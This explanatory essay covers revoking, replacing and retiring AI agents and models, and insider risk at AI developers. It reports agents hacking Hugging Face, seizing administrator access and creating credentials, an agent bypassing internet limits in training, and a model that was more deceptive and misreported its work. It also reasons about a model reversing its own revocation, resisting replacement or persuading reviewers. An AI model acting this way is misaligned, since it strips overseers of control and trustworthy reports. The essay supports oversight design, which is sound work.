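Detection was much slower in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). During that week, OpenAI would have had no reason to use even a perfect method of revocation.

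The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, responded faster to a different incident. On 28 July, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. That is less than half the time between the review and the stop in September, though an evaluation may be simpler to interrupt than the run OpenAI had to stop.

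### If agents control the identity system

On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI over a series of alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading public statements about safety. California also alleges that agents gained administrator access to identity systems, which decide which people and programs can log in, and to secrets systems, which store their passwords and keys.

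These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the state filed its claim. OpenAI's own August report describes something similar. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report states that agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and to credentials for several internal systems, and that a model created a new administrator credential in a separate test. OpenAI attributes the models' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations, but the same access has to be revoked whatever their purpose.

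If the allegation is true, revoking the agents' known credentials would not have been enough. Like an administrator who runs the staff directory, an agent with administrator access to the identity system could reverse its own revocation or lock out the people trying to stop it. It might also be able to change the records of who granted access to whom, which VERA and root-scoped quiescence both depend on. Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if the agent can't rewrite the ledger or forge signatures.

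The company would first have to regain control through an account that the compromised system cannot create or close. It could then replace the key that the identity system uses to sign credentials, so that services stop accepting credentials signed with the old key. If the company cancelled the agents' credentials before replacing the key, the agents could make more. Replacing the key would also log out legitimate employees and programs until they received new credentials.

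The company would still have to replace any secrets the agents had copied, as with the passwords that Muneeb Akhter allegedly took. If investigators couldn't trust the logs to show which secrets the agents had read, the company would have to assume the agents had read them all. Replacing 3,000 stored secrets by hand, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours.

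## Replacing and retiring AI models

Revoking an AI agent's credentials doesn't change the model behind it. If the company gives the same model new credentials, the problem may recur, so the company may prefer to put a different agent in the post. When one human administrator replaces another, the post clearly has a new holder, but a company can appear to replace an AI agent while leaving the cause of the problem in place.

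### A suspect replaced by its own copy

Suppose an agent that checks invoices has approved several false ones. An employee ends its session and starts another with the same model and instructions. Whether she has replaced the agent depends on what counts as the agent: the running instance, the model, the developer's family of models, or the memory that passes from one session to the next.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask which part of a language-model system, if any, could have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive messages in one conversation may go to data centres in different states, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. Moving the invoice agent to another server therefore doesn't replace it. A stronger candidate is the "virtual instance", meaning the model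 as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. By that standard, the employee has replaced the agent.

Replacing the instance works if the fault came from the conversation. For example, a supplier's invoice might have contained text that persuaded the agent to skip its checks, and the new instance has never read it. But if she gives the new instance the old transcript to continue the work, she may bring the fault back. As a model reads, it stores numerical records of each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to predict the next one. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links from the first 100 tokens to the next. These records aren't in the transcript, but a model with the same weights will recompute practically all of them when it reads the transcript. A different model would compute its own.

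If the model is the individual, the employee has not replaced it. The fault might be a learned tendency to trust invoices that look official, which every copy would have. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose views Beckmann and Butlin discuss, rejects the idea that the model is the individual, partly because a model's behavior varies so much between conversations. This variation matters less to a company looking for a fault, since all the copies can share a dangerous tendency that shows in only a few conversations. Beckmann and Butlin also describe research in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, led models to adopt a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. If the invoice model had such a persona, a fresh copy could behave well for weeks and still be no safer than the old one.

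Many agents also save notes between sessions. If the invoice agent has written "this supplier is pre-approved", a fresh copy that reads the note may approve the next false invoice. A model from another developer may do the same, because the note looks like company policy. In that case the company needs to erase the note but can keep the model.

The company could instead install the developer's next version. If the developer trained it from the same weights, or on much the same data, it may have the same tendency. The cautious choice is to treat the whole family as one model and exclude every version, though this would also exclude one in which the developer had corrected the fault.

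The company can find out what to replace without settling the philosophical question. It can show the false invoices to two fresh copies of the model, one with the notes and one without. If only the copy with the notes approves the invoices, the notes are the cause. If both approve them, the cause may be the weights or the instructions that the company gives every agent in the post. Testing a different model with the same instructions would help to tell which.

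This requires knowing which model did the work. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected OpenAI's GPT-4o, known for its warm manner, noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, according to IT之家's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report on GPT-4o's supporters. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said the switch was a safety measure. Anyone investigating a bad answer in such a conversation would need a record of which model wrote each message.

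### Which reasons for rotation apply to AI

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models with access to sensitive government systems pose the same kind of risk as human insiders. They define this risk as an insider using authorised access to do harm, deliberately or not. Terry Childs, the San Francisco administrator, is one of their human examples. Many existing rules define an insider as a person and so may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and decide in advance which behaviour should lead to revocation.

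The memorandum does not discuss rotation, where the comparison with human staff is weaker because a fault in a model may disqualify every copy, not just one worker. The US military's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. If most of them relied on one model, a serious fault could leave those users without service on the same day.

| Reason for rotating people | Fresh copy of the same model | Next version from the same developer | Model from another developer |
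|---|---|---|---|
| The successor has a different character | No | Partly | More likely, but weaknesses may overlap |
| The old relationship ends | Only if the company also clears the memory, and old tricks still work | Some old tricks may stop working | Old tricks are less likely to work |
| The holder fears dismissal | Little reason to, if it cares about the model's goals | Not established | Not established |
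| The successor reports what it finds | Only if it doesn't share the cause of the fault | Sometimes | More likely |

Suppose one administrator in five is dishonest. If a company replaces a dishonest administrator with someone chosen at random, the successor has an 80% chance of being honest. But if a fault in a model's weights makes it approve false invoices, a fresh copy will have the same fault.

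A briber has to start again with each new official, but an outsider who finds a way to mislead one copy of a model can use the same method on the rest. If the method cost him $5,000 to find and the company runs 1,000 copies, he has spent $5 per copy. Starting new copies every hour would not raise his costs, but installing a different model might force him to find a new method.

People also behave well because they fear losing their jobs, and it is unclear whether AI models have anything comparable to lose. Pistillo and colleagues cite artificial tests in which models tried to disable their oversight or copy their own weights, but caution that this behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use. A model that did act to avoid being replaced would have a reason to hide its faults from anyone who might replace it. The threat of replacement might still not deter a model if its replacement were a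 copy that would pursue the same aims.

A fresh copy of a model can sometimes expose what its predecessor did wrong, much as a stand-in at a bank can find a clerk's false entry. If text in the old conversation misled the first instance into approving an invoice, a copy that hasn't read that text may question the approval. But if the first instance approved the invoice because of a learned tendency, the copy will probably approve it too. A model's view of its own identity might also matter, because a model that regarded all its copies as itself could have a reason to protect them that a model identifying only with its current conversation would not have.

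### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose a company replaces a model that makes mistakes on 10% of invoices with another developer's model that has the same error rate. The company will still have the same number of mistakes. The replacement helps only if the new model re-examines the old one's work, as a new auditor does, and it helps more the less their errors overlap.

Let *p* be the chance that each model errs and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both err on the same invoice is

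*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation between errors | Invoices on which both err | Share of the old model's errors that the new one repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the new model would catch 36 of every 100 errors, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

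Errors can overlap this much even if the two developers share nothing. Suppose a tenth of the invoices are difficult, and each model gets those wrong 80% of the time and the rest wrong about 2.2% of the time. Each model then errs on 10% of invoices. Both err on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.022², or about 6.4%, because the same invoices are difficult for both. Ordinary programs can share failures for the same reason when separate teams write them to the same specification. Shared training data would add to the overlap.

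Measurements suggest that leading models' errors overlap heavily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, each from a different developer. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

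These correlations concern the size and direction of forecasting errors, so they can't go straight into the table, which covers right and wrong decisions. But they show how little a second forecast adds. If the errors of two equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √((1 + *r*)/2). The error falls by about 6% when the correlation is 0.77 and by 23% when it is 0.2.

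Part of the overlap may come from the events themselves. If two sensible forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong in the same direction, even though neither influenced the other. The gap between humans and models is also uncertain, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same 568 questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which supports choosing a replacement that shares neither. But they were also more alike between more accurate models, so a company that picks the two best models available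 may find them poor at checking each other. Some of this similarity may arise, according to the study, because certain wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models are therefore more likely to choose them.

Neither study measured misconduct. Two models could make the same factual mistakes but differ in their willingness to mislead a user, or the other way round. A company that wants one model to check another would do better to plant false invoices in its own files and count how many both models miss.

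### Removing a model before anyone relies on it

A developer can remove a model most easily while it is still in training. After an agent reached the outside internet during a training run in September 2026, OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said the training signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly. The penalty evidently hadn't been enough to prevent it.

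The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned to start a new run with additional alignment work and testing. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services, so the problem was not limited to one run. A successor that OpenAI trains in much the same way might repeat it. OpenAI also changed the working conditions by restarting its frontier training on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is sensible, but if the new models cause fewer incidents, it will be hard to tell whether the models or the conditions are the reason.

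OpenAI chose differently with another internal model that misbehaved during a limited rollout. IT Brief reports that the company suspended access, added tests based on the incidents, strengthened the model's alignment over long tasks and rebuilt parts of its monitoring, then brought the model back under restrictions. Retraining saves most of the investment in a model, but the developer has to trust that its new tests would reveal any remaining fault, because a model that had only learned to pass them would look as safe as one that had been fixed.

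GPT-6.1 Astra got further, with a launch planned for October 2026, but OpenAI shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that Astra was not the model involved in the September incident, and that OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", a model's tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the persistence that gets a model through a hard task can also lead it to exceed its instructions.

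OpenAI lost a product when it shelved the release, but no customer had to rebuild anything. GPT-6.2 Astra became available seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*. A new version number does not show how much of the shelved model remains in its successor. If OpenAI continued training from the same weights, some of the old tendencies could remain, and only tests of the new model could rule them out.

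### When users depend on the model

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year. It first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users needed more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, and preferred the model's style.

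OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Supporters replied that this figure understated demand, because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o. This time OpenAI did not reverse the removal, although about thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters on 28 February and a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October, as IT之家 reports.

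OpenAI had the power to remove the model on both occasions. Users couldn't stop it, but they could cancel their subscriptions, and that prospect may have led OpenAI to reverse the first removal. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. If the allegations are right, the warmth that harmed users also made them dependent on the model, which made it hard to withdraw. By contrast, OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025, when it could return to the earlier version and few people had had time to become attached to the new one.

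Businesses depend on models in a more practical way. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a developer, Patel (2026), asked on a Microsoft forum in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* whether a related model would disappear from Microsoft's service too, because he had to switch before his live system failed. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes a user who considers one version of it the only model fit for cybersecurity research. According to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*, others complain that transferring their documents and settings does not reproduce the rhythm of conversation they were used to. These users evidently regard the model, rather than its memory, as the individual they were talking to.

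Suppose a company uses one model in 40 processes and would have to spend $2,000 to adapt and retest each process for a different model. Replacing the model would cost $80,000, so the company will keep it if it expects a suspected fault to cost $50,000. If it used the model in only ten processes, replacement would cost $20,000, and the company would replace the model because of the same fault. A company that has built more on a model will therefore tolerate more risk before replacing it.

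Preparation can reduce this disruption. OpenAI now generally retires models that are two generations old, to free computing capacity for newer ones. This is close to rotation, since customers know the rule and can expect to move regularly. They have less time to become dependent on any one model, though each move is a burden. They also get notice, about two weeks for GPT-4o in February and a month for GPT-5.6. A model that turns out to be dangerous may have to be withdrawn the same day.

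A company could prepare for replacing an AI model by running its processes on another developer's model for a few days each quarter, much as banks send clerks on compulsory leave. It would find out which processes fail with the substitute while it could still switch back to the usual model. The substitute should have access only on those days, because otherwise the company would have to control two privileged components all year.

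### What retirement leaves in place

*Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that retiring a model almost never means deleting it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February but kept it available to software developers through its programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI scheduled only the oldest version in that interface for withdrawal, on 23 October.

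Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and writes a report on the model's deployment. Keeping old models available to the public is more expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, according to the company's announcement, as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate, deprives researchers of models they want to compare, and creates risks to safety and the models' welfare.

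Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, it was still available to paying users afterward, as an exception.

If a company stores a retired model's weights, investigators who discover a fault years later can test the original, and the company can bring it back if its successor turns out worse. If a model did value its own survival, storage would also give it less to lose from retirement, just as a general has less to lose from dismissal if he expects to become an ambassador rather than go to prison. But the company has to guard the weights indefinitely, because anyone who can copy them and has enough computing power can run the model.

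Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to publish the weights. A coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation argues that this would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 assessment rated the model a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover the emotional harm alleged in the lawsuits, and OpenAI could not recall copies that people had downloaded. The coalition asks OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model. OpenAI could agree to that and still decide who may run it.

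## People who build, run and inspect AI systems

A developer that stores a retired model's weights has to trust whoever can access them. The same is true of models in use, which a fairly small number of people can copy, alter or release. Developers also give access to contractors and outside evaluators, who have other employers.

### What each person could do

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the dangers of a developer's internal models into two groups: models that misbehave on their own, and employees or contractors who misuse, steal or secretly modify them. What an insider could do depends on the kind of access they have.

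| Who | What they could do | Could the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who can read the weights | Copy the model for someone who will strip out its safeguards | No, once the copy has left the company |
| Researcher who can alter training | Plant a fault, or corrupt the data and tests used for later models | Only by finding the fault and retraining |
| Tester with a version that has no safety filters | Use it to plan a cyberattack or a weapon | The access, but not the harm |
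| Engineer who can edit a deployed model's instructions | Change what the model tells every user | Yes, within minutes of noticing |
| Manager who approves releases | Release a model despite bad test results | Usually, unless the weights are public |
| Contractor | Misuse the access, or let others use it | The access, but not what they learned |
| Outside evaluator | Leak secrets or ways around the safeguards | The access, but not what they learned |

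Weights need the most protection because a thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

### Fewer people and two signatures

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies, and defined five levels of security. Its advice includes keeping every copy of the model weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights. Most staff can use the model through an interface that returns its output but never the weights. This barely limits their work, since most of it doesn't require reading all the weights.

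Suppose each authorised person has a 0.5% chance of being willing to steal the weights. If 200 people can copy them alone, there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing. With 20 people, the chance falls to about 10%. If the company also requires two people to approve any copying, a thief needs an accomplice among the 20, and the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.4%. The second approval adds little security, however, if the engineer giving it approves forty requests a day without reading them.

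Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, the company also reports letting computers run only approved software and limiting how fast data can leave its network. Because the weight files are so large, the speed limit gives the company time to notice a theft. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second.

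According to the essay, leading developers are at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders but not a well-resourced state. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a separate standard with a similar name. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders", such as an employee who works with a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches, or is expected to reach, its "Critical" capability level, but the essay describes the details as vague or missing.

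Other measures are still mainly recommendations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, lists time-limited access among its principles for admitting outside evaluators. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose storing model weights in tamper-resistant hardware and designing background checks for sensitive AI work. Some of them work for companies that could profit from such recommendations, and they disclose this.

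### What regulators would learn about insiders

Laws in California and New York require developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, but leave them a lot of freedom over what to include. Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard that would go beyond current practice, particularly on insiders.

A developer would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, such as using a model, retraining it or reading its weights, and how many can use versions without safety filters. It would describe its background checks, monitoring, and any operations that need more than one person's approval. It would also report breaches of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm, and how many people it had flagged as possible risks. Reports would be due every three months, and within 14 days of any change that undermined the developer's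 case that its internal models were safe.

The section on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a description of the controls to get around them. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from catching errors, so the annex's value depends on whether regulators can judge it.

Headcounts are easy to interpret and hard to dispute, but the number of people flagged in vetting is more ambiguous. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough. However, a company that never looks for disloyal employees would also report one.

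### The unapproved change to Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's existing review process for such changes.

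xAI therefore had a rule requiring approval but no mechanism that made approval necessary. It promised to add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The first measure prevents a repeat only if the system blocks unreviewed changes and the people who run it can't exempt themselves. Publication lets outsiders notice strange instructions, but only if the published version is the one in use. Monitoring shortens the time a bad change lasts but does not prevent it. This is more useful here than with stolen weights because xAI could restore the old instructions.

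### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, Anthropic planned to give it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On launch day, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

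A two-person rule for copying weights offers no protection in such a case, because someone who wants to attack a computer system only needs to use the model. Anthropic could end that use by closing the contractor's access, whereas it could not have recalled stolen weights. But the group would still know about any software flaws it had already found.

The case also shows why a developer should count the people behind each login. If a contractor with 50 employees appears on the access list as one account, the list understates how many people could misuse the model. Credentials tied to one person and one device would make access harder to share.

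Anthropic had two other lapses that spring. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview too early, and the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither lapse required a disloyal employee, so even perfect background checks would not have prevented them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security officers asked three members of its safety teams to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The officers found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with the researcher to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

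Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

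OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. In its statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it adds that its investigation found more than the researchers had mentioned in their public letter, but it did not specify what.

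The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing its intellectual property. Their letter says such contacts were coordinated with board members and senior executives, Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. It also says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

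The public evidence is not enough to show who is right. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak or an ordinary precaution with confidential work. The three had criticised the industry openly, which gives OpenAI a possible motive for retaliation. But Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise the company, as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less critical employees. An independent investigator could test this by comparing their conduct with other cases.

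If Wang's account is correct, her case involves a failure of revocation. She says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. If the access had expired when the recruiting work ended, its removal wouldn't have depended on anyone remembering her request, and OpenAI would have had one fewer reason to distrust her.

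The week between the phone checks and the dismissals was also risky. Anyone in that position would expect to be fired, and a disloyal employee whose accounts still worked could have used the time to copy files. OpenAI could have suspended access during the inquiry, as banks do during compulsory leave, and restored it if the suspicion proved wrong.

The dismissals may also affect people who still work at OpenAI. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Evaluators depend on employees to learn which logs to request and which tests went badly. If a company removes one contact for a good reason but other employees can't tell what it was, many of them may still stop sharing information with the evaluator.

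In a letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing. OpenAI said it agreed. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He sees a better early test in the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also make it easier to punish real leaks, since nobody could claim to have misunderstood them.

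### The board that could not remove Sam Altman

OpenAI could remove three employees in an afternoon, but three years earlier its board had failed to remove the chief executive. The board had more formal freedom to act than most boards, because it belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company and investors had no vote on it. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, even Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no direct say in how OpenAI was governed.

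On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned from the company. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, later reporting suggested that the directors believed Altman had misled them, in particular by giving one director the false impression that another wanted a third to leave the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives.

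The directors told the public and the staff almost none of this. Over the weekend, employees and investors pressed for Altman's return, but the board instead replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with another, Emmett Shear. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it was willing to hire their colleagues too. About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

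By Wednesday 22 November, Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had voted against him, left the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board after an investigation concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Transformer, the *Washington Post* reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

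The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman throughout those five days, and nobody showed that the vote was invalid. But the board lacked effective power because the company consisted largely of people who could leave. One engineer who resigns in protest loses a job and changes little. Microsoft's offer made the threat of a mass resignation credible because nearly everyone could move together to an employer with money and computers. Each of them would risk much less than an engineer resigning alone, and the board would be left with almost no staff.

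Closing Altman's accounts could not have changed this, because his power did not depend on them. The board might have had a better chance if it had first secured a successor the staff accepted, explained its reasons to senior employees and consulted Microsoft. But anyone it approached might have warned Altman, who could then have organised his supporters before the vote. Pakistan's prime minister faced the same dilemma with General Musharraf.

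If the directors misjudged Altman, the employees corrected a serious mistake; if not, they overruled the people who were supposed to oversee them. Either way, the board's legal powers did not determine the result. A developer that relies on its board to stop a dangerous project therefore needs to know whether staff would carry out the order.

### Rotating the people who work with a model

Someone who works with the same AI model every day may come to trust it too much, as an auditor may with a familiar finance director. A model could also deliberately influence its supervisors. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how well their models can shift people's judgement, especially on decisions about safety.

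In experiments, chatbots have matched or beaten humans at changing people's opinions. The same skill might help a model persuade a reviewer to approve something unsafe. These results are a reason for concern, but they do not measure the risk to developers' staff, because persuading an engineer who can inspect the model's work is different from changing a stranger's opinion.

Rotation helps only if the influence builds up slowly. If a model needs eight months of daily contact to win a reviewer's trust, six-month postings would prevent it. But suppose the model persuades 5% of reviewers in their first week and none later. Over three years, a single permanent reviewer would have a 5% chance of giving way, while the chance that at least one of six successive reviewers does so would be 26%. The model may be able to use the same argument on every newcomer. Developers would have to find out which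 pattern is closer to the truth to know whether rotation reduces or increases the danger.

The successor might still discover something by asking why a monitoring tool is switched off or why nobody has looked into a recurring warning. But she also has to learn which warnings matter, and the studies of auditors found stronger evidence of lost knowledge than of benefits from a fresh look. Few people understand the most advanced models, so a developer may have no equally good replacement for a reviewer.

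Rotation also spreads secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, considers how to protect the techniques that make AI models better. These exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a casual conversation. Its central recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that as few people as possible know all of it. Rotation works against this. A team of five that replaces two members a year will have shared its secrets with 15 people after five years, and revoking the access of the ten who have left doesn't remove what they know.

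Departing researchers' knowledge loses value over time. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that pace continued, someone who left 16 months ago would know methods that need about four times as much computing power as the latest ones. But some ideas stay useful for much longer, and a departing researcher may know plans as well as finished methods.

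A developer could get some of the benefit of rotation without teaching its secrets to more people. If 20 people already have clearance to review a model's work, the developer can randomly choose one of them as the second approver for each important decision. A model or colleague trying to influence the decision would not know whom to target. The developer could also require reviewers to take two weeks away from the model while another cleared colleague handles their cases. Moving staff out of the team altogether makes more sense in roles that need little secret knowledge, such as checking whether a model's answers follow a published policy.

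### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Developers have a reason to overlook faults in a model they want to sell, so outside evaluators provide a second opinion. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving these evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The next month Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

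Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A "black-box" evaluator can only question a model and read its answers, a "grey-box" one can see some of its internal signals, and a "white-box" one can examine its weights, design and training data. Their paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies. They identify seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to accidental exposure. One is "access persistence", in which an evaluator's access continues after it should have ended, as Wang says hers did.

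Black-box evaluators are the easiest to rotate. They learn few secrets, and a new team with its own tests may find faults that the old one missed. White-box evaluators are harder to rotate because each needs months to learn the system and leaves with valuable knowledge. A developer that kept one white-box evaluator and changed black-box evaluators often would expose fewer secrets than a developer that rotated both.

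Long service creates a different danger for the white-box evaluator. Its staff may go easy on the people they inspect because they have become friends or hope to be hired by them. The evaluator could send different people every couple of years, as audit firms rotate partners, while keeping its files and experience. Replacing the evaluator with another organisation would break more of these ties, but few organisations can do the work. The developer could also agree not to hire an evaluator's staff for a year after they leave.

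Withholding the most valuable secrets from evaluators makes it safer to admit them, but can keep them from finding the dangers they are there to look for. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes information about the design, or architecture, of its models because of the high risk of leaks. At OpenAI, the dismissed researchers had warned about new architectures that could make models harder to understand and control. An evaluator who can't learn about the architecture may be unable to judge that danger. The developer could instead show the design to two or three named evaluators in a secure room and not let them take copies away.

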